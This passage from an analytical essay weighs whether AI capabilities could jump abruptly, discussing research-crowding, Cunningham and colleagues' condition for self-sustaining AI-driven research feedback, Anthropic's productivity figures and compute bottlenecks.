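A well-funded field can still crowd into one method and overlook others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and that the transformer, a design introduced in 2017, has dominated most of the past decade despite its known limitations. They also cite a study which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They use this as a reason to doubt that AI research will speed up greatly, but it also supports Yudkowsky's point that a large advance could come from a neglected approach.

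Heavy investment probably makes jumps in AI ability rarer, but it could make any that still happen larger, because someone who found a better way to train AI today could run it on data centres that already exist.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A better filament did not help Edison's staff invent the next one, but an AI model can help write its successor. Earlier machines had weak versions of this feedback, for example when steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal. Cunningham and colleagues ask when feedback in AI would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would speed up its own progress with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is:

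return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning how little computing power software needs to reach a given ability, divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. A model gains 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index when efficiency rises 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The middle term, the increase in research productivity from each point, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, so research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to maintain the pace. AI supplies that doubling by itself if each of the 4.5 points makes research about 15 percent more productive.

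Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9 percent to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI of the later generation made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the overall pace of work has only doubled, as more recent evidence from Anthropic suggests, each point added about 4 percent.

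The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and an effect of 9 percent a point would exceed it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve.

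Anthropic's figures also show AI doing more of the research. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In its earlier report, *When AI builds itself*, Claude made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Neither figure measures how much faster research went. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report, warned that staff surveys are a poor guide to the speed-up and said that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

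Davidson's model shows how strong the feedback could become. Suppose that 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the quality of AI software, and that a doubling will need 100 times as much work when AI can replace them. If 100 million AI researchers could all work at once, they could finish those 4 million person-years of work within about a month. But they would probably get in one another's way, and they would need computing power for experiments. In 2024 experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

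Feedback could also produce a burst of progress that fades. Suppose a training process spends half its computing power on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve the other step. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another factor, the delay before a better model speeds up research, which affects how soon the feedback becomes visible.

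The AI Futures Project says its forecast contains no discontinuities, only very fast growth. The historical jumps are measured in years ahead of the earlier trend, and by that measure even fast growth takes time to add up to a large jump. If progress became ten times as fast and stayed there, AI would be ten years ahead of its earlier trend after about 13 months. At the 1.9-fold pace METR estimated for Anthropic, that would take 11 years.

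Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement can remove the obstacles to using AI, because those obstacles lie outside the software. But they concede that self-improvement could cause some abrupt changes in AI's effects, and that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if it happens.

### Four differences against two

Adding one missing ability is less likely to produce an abrupt gain in AI than adding one missing part was in machines, because AI abilities overlap, people can help with missing ones, performance improves by degrees, and investment is heavy. Instant distribution and feedback make an abrupt gain more likely. Feedback could outweigh all the other differences if it became self-sustaining, because each improvement would then speed up the next.

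The evidence does not settle whether that will happen. It is reasonable to give feedback the most weight if you expect AI to take over the last human tasks in research and software to keep improving without much more computing power, but little weight if you expect experiments, data and chip supply to hold research back. A self-sustaining loop could also improve AI mainly at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term, and it might change the rest of the economy much less.
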